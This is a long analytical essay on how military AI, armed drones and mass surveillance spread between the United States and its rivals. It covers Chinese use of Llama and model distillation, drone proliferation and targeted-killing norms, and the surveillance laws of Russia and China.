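Meta's licence for Llama forbade military use, and the company told Reuters that the Chinese army had no permission. It could do little more, because it can't switch off a model that runs on someone else's computer. Cheung calls such licence terms "paper tigers". Three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that it was making Llama available for American national security work, which conflicted with its own licence, as Fortune (2024) noted. China's military researchers had adapted the model before Meta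 opened it to the American military, so they can't have got it through American military use.

Llama probably sped up this work by two years at most. By November 2024, Chinese researchers could build on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than five times the size of the Llama model behind ChatBIT. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* describes how Chinese military researchers have since turned to DeepSeek's models.

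### Distillation

Keeping a model's weights secret does not prevent distillation, in which a developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages for Qwen2.5. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that distillation appeals to firms short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive answer and use it repeatedly. The student gains selected skills but remains weaker overall than its teacher.

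On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The companies allegedly spread millions of requests across many accounts, cloud services and intermediaries to avoid detection, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They also judged that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice without directing it.

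Chinese officials had already given their answer at talks in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne: distillation is a standard technique in AI development. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific. On the technique they are right, and the American agencies concede as much. Borrowing also runs the other way, since Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, found prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. But the American complaint is about how the companies got the answers, and the Chinese reply doesn't address disguised accounts or broken terms of service. (American AI companies are themselves facing lawsuits from authors and artists over what they trained on.)

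It is harder to say how much of Chinese models' progress is due to distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. Moonshot denied distilling American models to build its Kimi K3. Even Cheung, who is very critical of distillation, describes its role as important but "not decisive" in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*.

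Cheung also cites a test by Chinese researchers in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Anthropic's Claude, and a DeepSeek model named OpenAI as its creator. This is suggestive, but a model could learn the same answers from chatbot conversations posted online. The American agencies had better evidence if they saw the companies' request logs, but outsiders can't check it.

Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that researchers in one army unit had used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write summaries of software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run entirely inside military networks, because they couldn't trust a foreign service with classified material. Researchers at a university with close ties to the weapons industry used Claude to generate training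 data for a system that monitors social media. Cheung estimates that these papers appear a year or two after the work, so they probably understate what Chinese laboratories can do now. The Chinese army also seems to take the risk to its own models seriously, as researchers at one of its engineering universities proposed ways to stop others distilling them in January 2026.

### Does military use or commercial release matter more?

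On the evidence so far, commercial release gives rivals far more access to American AI than military use does. In all of these AI cases, Chinese researchers downloaded weights that a company had published or queried a service that a company sold. None captured a model from an American military operation. The NSA's exploits were valuable to Buckeye and APT31 because nobody could buy them. The strongest American language models, by contrast, are commercial products, and a rival learns more by querying one than by recovering a model from a crashed drone, whose onboard chip can run only a small one.

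Battlefield capture still matters for hardware, as the American copy of Iran's Shahed drone shows. It could also matter for some AI. A model that recognises tanks or submarines from data only a military can collect has no commercial equivalent, so an enemy would gain by recovering one intact.

A democracy could therefore refuse to use AI in war and still supply its rivals with most of what they have taken so far. Refusing to sell to rivals doesn't always stop them from using a model. Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China, but Chinese researchers used it anyway. Publishing weights gives a company even less control, because it can't take them back. Microsoft's patch made Jian useless on every computer that installed it, but Meta can't disable a copy of Llama on a Chinese army server. That copy will become outdated, though, so a rival gains from open weights only while American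 companies keep publishing better models than it can build or get at home.

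## Did American drone strikes lead other states to do the same?

In April 2012, John Brennan warned that not all the nations that might follow American precedents on drone strikes would share American interests or "the premium we put on protecting human life". The next day, Human Rights Watch argued that the American reasoning would not forbid Russia from killing an alleged Chechen militant in New York, or China from killing a Uighur separatist in Washington, if they said they were at war with these groups and the United States had not arrested the suspects. A writer for the legal site Lawfare was more hopeful and expected the rules Brennan had set out to help limit other countries' use of drones.

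Armed drones have since spread to more than fifty states, as Brennan seems to have foreseen. How much American strikes contributed to this spread depends on what those states copied and who sold them the aircraft.

### A looser meaning of "imminent"

The UN Charter lets a state use force without the Security Council's approval only in self-defence, "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack. Their traditional test comes from a nineteenth-century incident involving a ship, the *Caroline*. It requires a threat that leaves "no choice of means and no moment for deliberation", so it does not allow a strike on a suspected al-Qaeda planner who is asleep in Yemen.

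George W. Bush's administration avoided the problem by claiming to be in a war with al-Qaeda that had no geographical limits. When the CIA used a drone to kill a suspect in Yemen in November 2002, the UN's special rapporteur on executions, Asma Jahangir, wrote that it could set an "alarming precedent", almost ten years before Brennan used the word. Obama's officials wanted a firmer legal footing and got it by widening the meaning of "imminent".

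Schmidt and Trenta (2018), in *Changes in the Law of Self-Defence*, traced how they did it. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, began arguing inside the government for an "elongated" idea of imminence after he saw the evidence against Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born cleric in Yemen. Brennan defended a "more flexible understanding" in public in September 2011, around the time the United States killed Awlaki. Attorney General Eric Holder listed some of the criteria the following March. From these and later statements, Schmidt and Trenta drew five markers of the American position:

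- A state may use force although no attack has occurred and no international body has authorised it.
- It should consider the nature and immediacy of the threat.
- It may act because it has a window of opportunity.
- It should weigh the harm that would follow if it missed the window.
- It should weigh the chance that acting now will head off future disasters.

On this reading, someone planning an attack can pose an imminent threat even if the attack is months away, provided there may not be another chance to kill him.

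Schmidt and Trenta then looked for the markers in the speeches, legal opinions and military practice of eight countries. Four were American allies (Australia, Britain, France and Israel) and four were other powers with drones (Brazil, China, India and Russia). They adopted Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third of all states for a new norm, but eight countries are only about 4 per cent of the UN's members, too few to test it. The sample can show whether the states that matter most for the norm accepted it.

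### Who adopted it?

Britain moved furthest. In January 2014 the barrister Jemima Stratford advised parliamentarians that Britain had not adopted the American view of self-defence, which she thought illegal. The next year Britain carried out a targeted killing in Syria, and Prime Minister David Cameron justified it as self-defence. In January 2017 the attorney general, Jeremy Wright, argued that lawyers would struggle to define imminence with a test from the 1840s. His Australian counterpart, George Brandis, agreed three months later and did not consider the position controversial.

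Wright and Brandis both relied on principles that the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem had published in 2012. The State Department's legal adviser drew on the same principles in 2016. The matching text is good evidence of contact, but because it came from Bethlehem, it suggests that allied government lawyers were reading the same article and each other's speeches, rather than that two allies copied Washington.

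Israel influenced American policy on targeted killing. It resumed targeted killings at the start of the second Palestinian uprising in 2000, and the United States criticised them as extrajudicial. In November 2001 the United States became the first country to kill with an armed drone, in Afghanistan. Israel's Supreme Court set rules for targeted killing in 2006. It held that when a member of a terrorist organisation rests between attacks, the rest is "nothing more than preparation for the next hostile act", which meant the army did not have to show that he posed an immediate threat. Obama's lawyers later cited the ruling in their memo justifying the killing of Awlaki.

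France opposed the Iraq war, and in 2006 its government accepted pre-emptive strikes only against a clear and imminent threat and with the Security Council's authorisation. In 2015 it claimed self-defence for its own air strikes in Syria. Schmidt and Trenta conclude that France had by then met all their markers. But they also report that French secret services had carried out targeted killings under several presidents since the Algerian War, so France didn't need an American example to start killing this way.

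Indian politicians have cited American precedents most openly, but those precedents were an invasion and a commando raid, not Obama's drone strikes. In 2002, when Bush's doctrine of pre-emption was under discussion, the finance minister, Jaswant Singh, called pre-emption "the right of any nation to prevent injury to itself". Another minister later said that India had a better case for pre-emptive action against Pakistan than the United States had in Iraq. In May 2011, within a week of the American commando raid that killed Osama bin Laden, a senior politician of the BJP, then in opposition, said that India could not "be denied the right that the US has".

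Vladimir Putin stated the argument from precedent most clearly. If states were going to assert a principle of preventive force, he said, "Russia reserves the right to act similarly to defend its national interest". Russia had already threatened in 2002 to attack Chechen fighters in Georgia, so it had its own reason to want such a right. But in 2013 Putin criticised the way other countries used drones, saying that it was "not a videogame".

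In 2013 an official of China's Ministry of Public Security said that the police had considered an American-style drone strike to kill Naw Kham, a drug lord accused of murdering 13 Chinese sailors on the Mekong. They would have sent an unmanned aircraft carrying 20 kilograms of TNT. The police decided to capture him instead, and China tried and executed him. Schmidt and Trenta think the government wanted a public trial to show off its police and courts, and that legal scruples had little influence on the decision.

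In their abstract, Schmidt and Trenta name China, India and Britain as powers that "have largely followed this model". Their more careful conclusion puts China, Russia and Brazil among the states that had so far adopted neither the practice nor the legal argument. The conclusion fits the later record better, at least for China. Drone Wars UK, a British campaign group, found no indication as of November 2026 that China had carried out a drone strike in any conflict (*States operating armed MALE drones*, 2026).

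It is also hard to say why some states moved toward the American position. Schmidt and Trenta write that states seem to emulate the United States, and they cite the lawyer Michael Scharf's examples of governments that pointed to American practice: Turkey when it attacked Kurdish fighters in Iraq in 2008, Colombia when it bombed a rebel camp in Ecuador the same year, and Kenya when it entered Somalia in 2011. But they do not claim a direct cause, and their comparison of eight governments suggests that the threat from armed groups explains a good deal of the difference between them. Brazil had a strong aerospace industry and its own drones, but no terrorist enemy, and it criticised American strikes at the UN. India and Israel had suffered many attacks and wanted more freedom to use force. The American example cannot explain why the governments differed, because all eight knew what the United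 States was doing.

### Killing in half-secret

In *Killing Norms Softly*, Banka and Quinn (2018) studied how targeted killing became normal inside the United States. From 1976 to 2001, American governments acted as though an executive order against assassination tightly limited what the CIA could do. After the September 11 attacks, officials secretly reinterpreted the order. The targeted killing programme then gradually became known through leaks, selective disclosures and partial acknowledgements, while remaining officially secret. Banka and Quinn call this "quasi-secrecy" and argue that it can make a forbidden practice acceptable at less risk than an open campaign for it. They don't claim that the government planned this from the beginning.

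In their account, US officials most needed to persuade the American public, Congress and the courts. That helps explain why officials made their legal arguments so late. For most of the first decade of strikes, foreign governments could see what the United States was doing but had little official reasoning to quote.

Other governments have kept their drone strikes partly secret too. Palestinians began reporting Israeli drone strikes in 2004, but Israeli officials first admitted to them in July 2022, when the military censor lifted a gag order. Pakistan announced its first strike in September 2015 but never published a full legal justification. This is weak evidence that they imitated the United States, because governments have always had reasons to keep killings quiet.

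Pakistan's strike also shows the limits of the argument about imminence. It followed an attack on an army-run school that had killed 150 people, but it took place inside Pakistan, and a government that bombs rebels on its own territory does not need the international law of self-defence. By 2023, 15 states had used large armed drones inside their own borders and 12 had used them in other countries, according to updates on the page for Drone Wars UK's *Death on Delivery*. The looser reading of "imminent" therefore can't explain most of what new owners have done. The report itself counts at least 943 civilian deaths in African drone strikes between November 2021 and November 2024, in countries including Ethiopia, Mali, Burkina Faso and Nigeria.

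Those governments may still have copied the method. Drone Wars UK thinks that several African states are "aping the counterterror strategy of western states". In a policy brief for the Egmont Institute in Brussels, Goxho (2026) writes that Western governments turned to drones and local partner forces after Iraq and Afghanistan to avoid the political damage of soldiers' deaths, and argues that the same motive still draws states to drones. A government such as Mali's could reach that conclusion without the American example.

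The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Fortune (2016) that only the United States and a handful of allies could afford the satellites, data links and foreign bases needed to strike anywhere in the world. States with Chinese drones could fly them only a few hundred miles from their controllers. Most of the cross-border strikes that followed have been against neighbours. Turkey has attacked Kurdish fighters in Iraq and Syria, Algeria accused Morocco of killing three people in trucks on its territory in 2021, and Niger accused Chad of a drone attack in October 2026, which Chad denied. These cases come nearest to what Brennan feared, but none of these states is an American rival.

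### Who would sell one?

Governments that couldn't get armed drones couldn't follow the American example. Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had them, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020). Israel built its own and Britain bought American ones. So after nine years of American strikes, very few states had done the same, although the strikes were well known and many governments had enemies they would have liked to kill this way.

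One obstacle was the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement that a group of Western governments set up in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. Its strictest category covers any unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members are supposed to export these only in exceptional cases. The Reaper, the main American armed drone, fell into this category. China was not a member of the regime.

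In *Who's prone to drone*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) tracked which countries pursued and obtained armed drones in each year from 1994 to 2019. Until 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference to its chances of doing either. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely both to seek armed drones and to get them. The researchers attribute the change to China's entry into the market, because Chinese exports made drones easier to get for non-democracies in particular. They also found that states seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones, so threats such as terrorism were not the only motive.

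*Droning On* (2017), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drones. The later study is more useful here because it allows the effect of regime type to change over time. Its weakness is that 2011 was also the year of the Arab uprisings, after which several Middle Eastern autocracies went to war and had new uses for drones. However, purchase records support the supply explanation. Drone Wars UK found that nine of the eleven states that first acquired large armed drones between 2013 and 2018 got them from China.

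The number of owners has more than doubled since then. Drone Wars UK counts only large reusable drones, not those that destroy themselves in the attack. The 2019 figure is the original three owners plus the 18 newcomers that Horowitz and his colleagues counted.

| Date | States with armed drones | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2011 | 3 | Horowitz and colleagues |
| End of 2019 | 21 | Horowitz and colleagues |
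| May 2022 | 26 | Drone Wars UK |
| March 2023 | 34 | Drone Wars UK |
| March 2025 | 48 | Drone Wars UK |
| November 2026 | 54 | Drone Wars UK |

Some of the 54 may not be able to fly their drones. Jordan seems to have withdrawn its Chinese drones from service, and Turkmenistan may have bought its Turkish ones for parades. The Australian Army Research Centre gives a total of 118 nations with armed military drones. That total must use a broader definition, since the centre also gives a figure of just over 40 for 2024.

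### Did American refusals slow the spread?

The United States rarely sold armed drones, even to allies. In 2015 the political scientist Michael Horowitz said that restricting sales to close allies could push them to build their own drones or import them from other countries (quoted in FPRI, 2015). He was commenting on an announcement by Italy, France and Germany, which he took as evidence that advanced drones would probably spread whatever Washington did. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, urged the Trump administration to loosen the limits and treat drones more like ordinary aircraft. In July 2020 the administration reinterpreted the missile export rules to allow more sales.

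Five American partners turned to China for drones. Saudi Arabia ordered them in 2014, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates had theirs by 2015, and Egypt and Jordan followed in 2016. The Emirates went on to use armed drones in Yemen and Libya. In 2020 the State Department approved a sale of Reapers to the Emirates, but the Biden administration paused it, and the Emirates also bought Turkish drones.

Refusing to sell did not keep the Emirates from getting armed drones. If they had waited for American approval, they would have had none before 2020, so buying from China got them drones at least five years sooner. But the United States could have sold them Reapers well before 2015, and its refusals probably delayed each of these customers by a few years. The refusals may also have left them with worse aircraft, since Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale and Iraq had only one in working order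 by 2019.

India is the case in which a lack of American supply mattered longest. It tried for many years to buy the armed version of the American SeaGuardian, which it had leased unarmed, while working on a large drone of its own, and it gave up on its own in January 2024. It finally signed for 31 American drones that October, with delivery expected in 2029, and a trade dispute has since put the deal in doubt. Pakistan, meanwhile, has bought drones from both China and Turkey. A policy meant to keep a dangerous weapon from spreading thus held back a democratic partner for longer than it held back the Gulf monarchies. (India is now an arguable case, but it was a democracy on most measures for much of this period.)

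CNAS blames the American export rules for Turkey's rise as a drone exporter, as well as China's. According to CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), Turkey, China and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries after 2018. Turkey made 65 per cent of the sales, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent, and the 2020 reinterpretation of the rules made little difference. Small Wars Journal (2026) found a similar pattern in Africa, where only 29 of the 247 American drones it counted had arrived after 2020.

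That explanation works better for China than for Turkey. Turkey is a member of the missile regime, and its best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries far too little weight to fall into the regime's strictest category. NATO members that could hope to buy American drones, including Poland, Romania and Croatia, have bought it too. Price must be a large part of the reason. Croatia paid about $95 million for six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, while Germany is paying €1.9 billion for eight American SeaGuardians. The contracts cover different things, and the SeaGuardians are far more capable, but Croatia could hardly have afforded them.

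CNAS credits the success of Turkish drones to quick delivery and good press from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Most countries that have bought armed drones since 2021 were therefore responding to Turkish drones destroying tanks and artillery, which they had not seen American drones do in strikes on al-Qaeda suspects. If the United States helped make Turkey a supplier, it did so less through export rules than through earlier measures against Turkey. *Turkey's Drone Industry* (Sainz 2026) traces the industry to state-backed domestic production after past sanctions.

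American sales might have come with more conditions. Small Wars Journal notes that China attaches no human rights conditions to its sales. It is unclear how much such conditions would have achieved once Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates had the aircraft.

### The Shahed and its American copy

An autocracy set the example with the Shahed-136 and a democracy copied it, which makes the case a useful check on the idea that democracies have a special influence. The Shahed is a small propeller-driven drone that flies to a preprogrammed target and explodes on arrival. The US Army gives it a range of about 2,000 kilometres with a 40-kilogram warhead. The warhead is too light for the drone to fall under the strictest category of the Missile Technology Control Regime. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook chapter *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed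 aerial vehicles* notes that no binding international instrument deals specifically with armed drones.

Iran began supplying Russia with Shahed drones in 2022, and Russia has fired them at Ukraine in large numbers ever since. Iran struggled to keep up with demand, so Russia built a factory to make them under licence. Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran* cites an estimate from the Institute for Science and International Security that the factory had a target of 25,000 drones a year and was probably making about 18,500. Russia has also changed the design. *UAVs* (2026), a study by the London institute IISS, describes how Russia replaced the Iranian antenna that protects the drone's satellite navigation from jamming, first with a Russian model and then with a more capable Chinese one.

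The American copy is called LUCAS (Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System). A US official told The War Zone (*U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat For The First*, 2026) that the military "got hold of an Iranian Shahed" and reverse-engineered it. The Arizona company SpektreWorks first developed LUCAS to imitate the Shahed in training, and showed it at the Pentagon in July 2025. A month later, the US Air Force began looking for an "exact replica" of the Shahed. By December, a task force in the Middle East had LUCAS drones, which cost about $35,000 each. On 28 February 2026 it fired them at Iran, in the first American combat use of long-range drones of this type. Iran attacked the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain with Shaheds the same day.

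US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, announced that the drones were "modeled after Iran's Shahed drones" and were delivering "American-made retribution". The programme was well under way before the war, although "retribution" suggests retaliation. The United States copied the Shahed because it had one to take apart, had watched Russia use thousands of them for years, and had long-range missiles that were expensive and in short supply. It didn't need to cite Iranian conduct to justify using the drones, because attacking military targets with a cheap drone raises no legal question that attacking them with a missile doesn't.

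The War Zone traces the Shahed to an Israeli concept with German roots, so it isn't purely an autocratic invention. According to CNAS, weapons that circle and then dive on a target date from the late 1980s, but few countries took much interest until Azerbaijan used them successfully in 2020. American engineers could have built something like LUCAS years earlier, but they did so after a rival had shown that such drones were worth having in quantity. The copy went from a Pentagon courtyard to combat in about seven months. Copying has gone the other way too. In August 2023 Iran displayed a drone that many analysts thought looked like a clone of the American Reaper.

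Iran's Shahed drone spread faster than the American Predator, reaching Russia by sale and licence and the United States by capture. If openness or moral standing made other states more likely to copy democracies' weapons, the Predator should have spread faster. This is only one case, and a cheap drone is easier to copy than an expensive one, but it is evidence against the idea that other states pay closer attention when a democracy goes first.

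### Which channel did most?

Supply mattered most in determining which states have armed drones. About 33 of the 54 states on Drone Wars UK's list first bought them from China between 2013 and 2018 or from Turkey since 2021. Without those two exporters, armed drones would probably belong only to the United States, Israel, some rich American allies and the few countries able to build their own.

The American example had an earlier influence, on whether governments wanted armed drones. The finding about status suggests that some governments bought them partly because important countries had them, and American strikes had done more than anything else to make the weapon famous. Nobody can measure this effect properly, because every country had heard of the Predator, which leaves no comparison group. The effect was not strong enough to spread armed drones by itself, as the years before 2011 show,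 and much of their publicity has since come from Turkey's wars.

The American precedent influenced allies, who came to defend targeted killing in similar words, but it has had little visible effect on rivals. China has no known drone strikes, so the precedent has not accelerated its use so far. Iran's first known strike came in Syria in 2016, and Russia's own armed drone entered service only in 2020. Russia has used its drones mainly in its war against Ukraine, and that invasion did not stem from the Obama administration's legal arguments for drone strikes. If the United States had never fired a missile from a Predator, the greatest difference would probably have been in Britain and Australia. Israel would still have had its drones and its court ruling, and Turkey would still have had a conflict with Kurdish fighters.

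## Did Western mass surveillance change how China and Russia watch people?

The United States clearly used armed drones first, so the only doubt was how much its example mattered. With mass surveillance, it is also disputed who came first. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had copied at the NSA. They showed that the agency collected records of millions of Americans' phone calls and, through a programme called PRISM, obtained foreigners' emails and messages from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Over the next three years Russia and China passed laws that gave their police more access to data, and officials in both countries pointed to the United States when they did. But both governments had started building their surveillance systems long before the public heard of PRISM.

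### SORM and the Golden Shield

Russia's system is called SORM, the System for Operative Investigative Activities. A KGB research institute developed the technology in the mid-1980s, according to Privacy International's *Lawful interception*. In the United States and western Europe, police who want to tap a phone take a court order to the phone company, which makes the tap and passes on the results. A Russian phone company has to install a box that connects its network by cable to the FSB, the KGB's main domestic successor. FSB officers can listen without telling the company whose calls they are tapping.

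Russian lawmakers began requiring court warrants in 1995 but left the KGB's method in place. An officer has to obtain a warrant but doesn't have to show it to the operator, according to Agentura.ru, a Russian website that covers the security services. In July 1998 the FSB extended the system to internet providers. A 1999 report on Politech, a mailing list about technology and politics, quoted an adviser to the Russian parliament as saying that providers were gradually complying to keep their licences.

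China's Golden Shield is a Ministry of Public Security project to computerise policing and monitor what people do online. Stanford University's *The Great Firewall of China* says the project began in the 1990s and first appeared publicly at a Beijing trade show in 2000. Open Society Foundations' *Breaking Through the "Golden Shield"* (2004) quotes a Chinese official who described the aim as "an electronic police system" with a powerful team of cyber police.

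By 2000 Russia already had working interception equipment and rules that forced companies to install it, and China's police ministry was designing a national system. The systems they used after 2013 extended what they already had. This is much better evidence of parallel development than Iran's early hacking, which had destroyed nothing abroad before Stuxnet.

Going further back, a democracy did spy in bulk before SORM existed. From 1945 to 1975, American telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of millions of international telegrams. American agencies also used electronic surveillance to harass civil rights activists and protesters, which led Congress to restrict it in 1978 (Feldstein 2022, *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*). But the Soviet secret police were opening letters and tapping phones before the NSA was founded. SORM's most distinctive feature, access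 without the operator's knowledge, was their own, whereas PRISM depended on companies answering legal demands.

### What Western companies sold

Western companies contributed more to China's early Golden Shield than the example of Western spying did. Canada's Nortel and America's Motorola, Sun Microsystems and Cisco sold China routers, firewalls and other network equipment, according to the University of Alberta. Nortel also helped China move from blocking foreign websites at the border to filtering what individual users could see. Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information that they used to convict Shi Tao, a journalist who shared details of official restrictions around the Tiananmen anniversary in 2004. Yahoo's former chief executive apologised to Shi's relatives in 2007, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Internet Providers and the 'Great Firewall of China'*.

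The most serious accusation is against Cisco. In 2011 members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China suppresses, sued the company in the United States. They alleged that it had designed custom software in California for the Golden Shield, and that the police used it to find, arrest and torture believers. Cisco denied adapting its equipment to help Chinese officials police the internet. On 23 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended the case by narrowing the use of a 1789 law against companies, according to a Reuters report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026). The allegations therefore never went to trial. A commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the justices could have sent the case back for lower courts to examine the evidence.

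These sales belong to the supply channel. The Chinese police had already decided what they wanted, so the sales mainly affected how soon they got it and how well it worked. In 2003 Cisco sued the Chinese company Huawei for copying its router software, which suggests a Chinese substitute was no more than a few years behind.

### Russia after Snowden

Within weeks of the first disclosures, Sergei Zheleznyak, a deputy speaker of Russia's lower house of parliament, promised a law to make foreign internet companies keep their servers under Russian jurisdiction. He called this a defence of Russia's "digital sovereignty". Frolov (2013), in *Digital Sovereignty Is the Right to Spy on Citizens*, thought the government really wanted a Russian version of PRISM because it feared how quickly its opponents could organise on American social networks.

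Little came of the promise for almost a year. In April 2014 a Moscow city lawmaker, Alexei Lisovenko, was trying to revive the idea and again cited Snowden, as Rothrock (2014) reported in *The Kremlin's Digital Gulag*. Deputies introduced a bill on 24 June, the Duma approved it on 4 July, and Putin signed it on 21 July. The law requires anyone who collects Russians' personal data to store and process it in databases inside Russia.

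Russian officials said the main purpose of Russia's data localization law was to protect citizens from foreign companies and foreign surveillance. In *Russia's new personal data localization regulations*, Savelyev (2016) rejected this explanation. He was a lawyer for IBM in Moscow, so his employer had an interest in the matter, but his reasons are good. Companies may still send the data abroad once they have stored it in Russia. The NSA already did much of its spying outside the United States, and gathering a country's data in one place gives foreign spies an easier target.

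The drafters' explanatory note also justified the law as being in line with the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. But the ruling it referred to came from a different court, the European Union's Court of Justice, and concerned links in Google's search results. Since the drafters confused the two courts, they probably settled on the policy first and looked for a precedent afterwards.

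Better evidence of the motive comes from before the disclosures. In March 2012 Sergei Smirnov, the FSB's first deputy director, told a meeting of security officials from Russia, China and Central Asia that Western intelligence agencies were using blogs to overthrow governments. He admitted that the FSB had "not yet developed" a response. The journalist Andrei Soldatov, who describes the speech in *FSB Will Welcome Russia's Internet Server Law* (Soldatov 2014), explains that SORM gave the FSB access to servers in Russia, but the big social networks kept theirs abroad. The 2014 law addressed that problem. Smirnov was not defending a bill, and he spoke 15 months before anyone could cite Snowden.

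Savelyev lists other reasons for the new policy besides Snowden, including the Arab uprisings, terrorist attacks in Russia in December 2013, the Ukrainian crisis and Western sanctions. Officials also worried that Russia might be cut off from the global internet and lose access to data held abroad. The timing suggests that Ukraine was the trigger, since the bill made no progress while the disclosures were fresh and passed in under a month once Russia had annexed Crimea.

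Brazil is a useful comparison because it had no SORM to extend. The NSA had spied on its president, and public anger led to a similar proposal for local storage, which Brazil dropped before passing its internet law in April 2014. *Striking the Balance between Human Rights Online and State Security Concerns*, by Pollicino and Soldatov (Oleg, not Andrei), reports that a German law requiring phone and internet companies to store communications records locally was due to take effect in July 2017. The disclosures alone could therefore push a government towards local storage, though not always far enough to pass a law. They probably brought Russia's law forward by a few months at most.

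The Yarovaya laws, two sets of counterterrorism amendments named after the legislator Irina Yarovaya, owe even less to the American example. Putin signed them on 7 July 2016, after parliament rushed them through without adequate debate, according to Human Rights Watch (2016). Snowden, by then living in Russia, called the signing a "dark day for Russia", as Bodner (2016) reported in *What Russia's New Draconian Data Laws Mean for Users*. From July 2018 phone and internet companies had to keep customers' calls and messages for six months and hand them to the security services on a court order, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's 'Big Brother' Law Enters Into Force* (2018). An earlier law, passed after the 2013 attacks, had made internet services keep records of who communicated with whom, but not the content. The United States has no general rule that companies must store the content of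 everyone's calls, so Russian officials had no American model to cite, and they don't seem to have cited a British one either.

### China cites an American wiretapping law

Chinese officials cited American law by name. In November 2014 China published a draft counter-terrorism law that would have required internet and phone companies to keep their servers and Chinese users' data in China and to build "technical interfaces" into their services. Washington regarded these interfaces as back doors for the police. Obama raised the bill with Xi Jinping in September 2015, according to Space War.

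In December 2015, days before the final vote on China's anti-terror law, the US State Department expressed "serious concerns" about it. The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Hong Lei, accused the United States of double standards. He said that in writing the law "we referred to the laws of other countries, including the United States", and cited the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), Business Insurance (2015) reported. CALEA is a 1994 law that requires American phone companies to build networks that police with a warrant can tap. After the vote on 27 December, Li Shouwei, a legislative official, said the rule on technology companies was "basically the same as what other major countries in the world do", according to the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy's *China-Internal*. The state newspaper China Daily made the same argument in *Drop hypocritical criticism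 of China's anti-terror law* (2015).

This is the clearest use of precedent in the surveillance record, and Hong said that American law had influenced the drafting of the law as well as its defence. The text doesn't support his claim. The clause in the draft closest to CALEA was the one about built-in interfaces. The final law dropped that clause and the requirement to store data in China, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings. It kept a duty to help the police decrypt messages. CALEA is a poor model for that duty because it doesn't require a phone company to decrypt messages when it has no key. If the drafters had been copying CALEA, they would more likely have kept the interface clause and dropped the decryption duty.

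American and corporate objections therefore probably changed the law more than the American example did, but their effect didn't last. China's cybersecurity law, passed in November 2016, required operators of critical infrastructure to store personal data in China after all. The American example did help Beijing in one way, because American diplomats had to explain why they objected to China tapping phones through phone companies when the United States did the same.

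### Did anyone answer the American limits?

The United States also limited its own surveillance somewhat. In January 2014 Obama ordered the intelligence agencies to extend some privacy protections to foreigners. In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

Russia and China don't seem to have limited their own surveillance in response to the American reforms, or even to have publicly credited them. Russia passed its data storage law six months after Obama's order. China passed its counter-terrorism law six months after the Freedom Act, and Russia's Yarovaya laws followed half a year later. Europe's cutback had no visible effect either. In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required phone and internet companies to keep communications records for at least six months. The next month, Russia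 imposed a six-month requirement on internet services.

This is weak evidence about restraint in general, because the American limits were modest. The NSA kept PRISM, and the law Hong cited, CALEA, stayed in force, so a suspicious government had good reason to think little had changed. Still, the Russian and Chinese laws largely targeted domestic opponents and terrorism, and it is hard to see why either government would have feared these less if the NSA had done more to limit itself.

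### Home-grown technology

The disclosures probably affected government purchasing more than any other policy. Documents that journalists published in spring 2014 showed that NSA staff had opened parcels of Cisco equipment bound for foreign customers and planted spying devices inside before sending the parcels on. They also showed that the agency had broken into Huawei's network. This gave foreign governments a practical reason to replace their American routers, whatever they thought of the legal arguments.

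China's national security law of July 2015 required key networks and information systems to be "secure and controllable", according to Lincoln Daily News' *China passes controversial counter-terrorism law*. American officials argued that the counter-terrorism law, combined with draft rules for banks and insurers and a series of antitrust investigations, put unfair pressure on foreign companies. A June 2015 Russian law gave domestic software preference in state purchasing. Savelyev explains that the software must have a Russian owner and that no more than 30 per cent of its sales revenue may go to foreigners as licence fees.

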